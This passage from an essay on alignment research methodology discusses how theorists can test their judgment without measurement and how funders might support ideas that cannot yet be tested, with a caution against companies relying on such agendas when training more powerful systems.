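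Researchers can also test their judgment without measuring anything. A theorist can predict whether three named critics will find a fatal flaw in a proposal within six months, or whether a definition will survive an attempt to build a counterexample. tsvibt's exercise of inventing proposals and breaking them is a demanding test that uses no numbers. MIRI's leaders forecast and graded their progress on very abstract theory, though they assigned the grades themselves. Alice did produce a result, a better understanding of why the problem is hard. She would get no credit for this in a system that rewarded only positive results, but a funder that pays for well-explained obstacles could have kept her in the field.

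The objection is partly right. Some ideas need years before anyone can state a fair test, and a funder comparing them with work that already has results will tend to choose the work with results. Funders could reserve a fixed share of the budget for such ideas and judge them over a longer period, by asking informed critics whether the questions have become clearer. The researchers who receive that money would have more freedom to follow their own judgment. A company deciding whether to train a more powerful system should not rely on their judgment in the same way, because it cannot count on an agenda that nobody can test yet to succeed by a given date.
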